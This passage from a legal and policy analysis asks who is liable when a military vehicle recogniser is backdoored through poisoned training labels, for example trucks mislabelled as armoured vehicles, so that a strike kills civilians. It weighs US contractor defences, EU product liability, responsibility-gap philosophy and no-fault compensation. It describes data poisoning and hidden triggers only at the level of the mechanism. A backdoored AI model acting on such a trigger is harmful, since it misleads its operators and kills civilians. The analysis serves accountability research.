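If the government buys a recogniser by name, or specifies its accuracy but not its training data, the developer probably can't use the *Boyle* defence. The U.S. Supreme Court repeats an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but leaves its construction to the manufacturer. State law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because nothing in the contract forbids it. Similarly, an accuracy target of 95 per cent does not stop a developer from checking its labels.

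The answer is less clear if the government hands over 100,000 labelled frames and orders the developer to train on all of them. The false labels are then part of the order, much as the outward-opening hatch was part of the helicopter's design. The developer could say that it knew of no danger to warn about and that the model conformed exactly to the order. The family could answer that officials chose the files without choosing the rule about marked trucks, so there was no deliberate government decision to protect. The developer seems to have the better argument if it could not change or reject the frames. It would lose much of that advantage if its contract also required it to check the labels and it didn't, because its position would then resemble that of Fluor, which the Army had not authorised to leave Nayeb alone even though it had approved him.

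American courts often distinguish a design defect, which affects every unit, from a manufacturing defect, which makes some units differ from the design. *Boyle* mainly concerns designs. A backdoor looks like a design defect because every copy of the model contains it, but also like a manufacturing defect because it was not part of the intended design. A court would do better to ask whether officials considered and approved the feature that caused the harm, which they will almost never have done for a hidden backdoor.

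### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive would make a claim easier in principle. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. Victims must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

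Several of its rules fit data poisoning well. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party, such as the adversary, helped cause the harm. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version, which could apply to an integrator that retrains a recogniser. A manufacturer may escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that defence would be hard to sustain if the training data contained trucks labelled "armoured vehicle".

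The Directive has no general exclusion for military products, but applying it to a targeting system would be new. A court would have to decide what safety the public is entitled to expect from software that helps armies find targets. If the strike took place outside Europe, the court might also have to apply another country's law.

The family could not rely on the training data requirements in the EU's AI Act, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In 2025 the European Commission also dropped a proposed directive that would have made some fault-based claims involving AI easier.

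Claims against European governments are no more certain to succeed. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims from relatives of civilians killed in an air strike that a German officer ordered near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2009. It held that the ordinary law on official wrongdoing did not cover armed operations abroad. In 2022, however, a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007.

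### Whether anyone is fairly to blame

Some philosophers doubt that courts could always find a suitable defendant even if every immunity disappeared. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a person did it. The programmer may have warned buyers that the weapon could choose the wrong target. The commander gave an order but did not control which target the weapon chose. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Others call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because he thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths.

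Poisoning seems to widen the responsibility gap, because neither the programmer nor the commander chose the false rule about marked trucks. But the adversary did choose it, and he is plainly to blame in the vehicle recogniser case, even if no court can reach him. The recogniser also differs from the weapons Sparrow had in mind, since a person still decides whether to fire.

Marcus Schulzke replied in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that responsibility for autonomous weapons is shared among the people who shape and limit what they do, including developers and military and political leaders. West similarly argues that command and state responsibility are enough to prevent a gap in responsibility. She argues that commanders who rely on AI need predictability, training and discipline. A backdoor makes the system less predictable without the commander knowing, so her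 argument is stronger for state responsibility than for command responsibility.

Assigning blame to several parties does not guarantee payment. Suppose a family sues, and a jury blames the government for 50 per cent of the harm, the integrator for 30 and the developer for 20. Because the government is immune, the family receives only half of its damages if each company owes only its own share. Some American states can make one defendant pay the others' shares in certain cases, which would protect the family but might make a small developer pay for the government's mistakes. If the jury finds that every party took reasonable care, the family receives nothing.

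### Payment without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong, not a crime. In a second *War Torts* article, published in 2022, she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts of war, with or without AI. Under that proposal, the state that struck the marked truck would owe the family compensation even if its commander had made a reasonable mistake.

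The wider proposal suits data poisoning better. A scheme limited to AI errors would make families prove that software had contributed to a strike, which they rarely could. It would also treat two equally innocent families differently if a poisoned model caused one strike and an old database entry caused the other. Under the wider scheme, neither family would need to know how the error arose, and the government could pay without revealing the trigger.

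The main objection to guaranteed payment is that it might make suppliers less careful. Governments could reduce this risk by paying families first and then recovering the money from any contractor that had neglected its checks. The contractor would still dispute the evidence, but families would not have to wait for the result. A rich state might also treat compensation as the price of careless bombing, which seems a reason to keep criminal and disciplinary penalties alongside payment.

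Existing schemes are much weaker because they let the government decide whether to pay. The US Foreign Claims Act compensates people abroad for some harm by American forces but excludes combat. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments to civilians harmed by US operations. These payments give victims no legal right to compensation and are not an admission of fault. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon offered condolence payments, but its review found no violation of law.

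Larger payments are possible. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died on the airliner, without admitting legal liability. The settlement provided $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. At $150,000 each, compensation for 150 deaths at the school in Minab would cost $22.5 million, more than seven times the annual limit Congress set in 2019.

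### Who would pay on each route

On route (a), the government could probably make its prime contractor replace the recogniser if the backdoor was a latent defect. If that contractor was the integrator, it would try to recover the cost from the developer, subject to any limit in their agreement. Because the government did not dictate the open data, the family would have a realistic negligence claim against a developer that had never sampled its sources. Against a careful developer the claim would probably fail, and the family would depend on a voluntary payment from the government. If the Product Liability Directive applied, even a careful developer might have to pay.

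Route (b) gives the family the least, although it presents the strongest case for blaming the government. The government supplied the false labels but has immunity, and a developer that had to train on them has its best chance of using the *Boyle* defence. The government would probably pay for retraining, since its own footage was defective. A family might still win a claim against a contractor that had agreed to check the labels and failed. Otherwise, the family could get compensation only from a voluntary payment or a no-fault scheme.

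On route (c), the developer would normally owe nothing because it delivered a clean model. The integrator would be the obvious party to sue if it had chosen the frames and accepted the labels itself. It would have a much stronger defence if military analysts had approved each label and ordered it to use them.

The government might nevertheless pay most of the integrator's repair bill on this route. If it buys retraining by the hour on commercial terms, the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets it demand corrections for up to six months after it accepts the last work, unless the contract sets another period. It pays the hourly rate for these corrections minus the profit, which the standard terms put at 10 per cent of the rate. For 500 hours of repairs at $200 an hour, it would pay $90,000 instead of $100,000. After that period, it could demand free corrections only in cases such as fraud or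 wilful misconduct by managers, or if the company had kept an employee whom managers had reason to think was habitually careless. If an adversary waited a year to use the trigger, the government could therefore have to pay for the whole repair.
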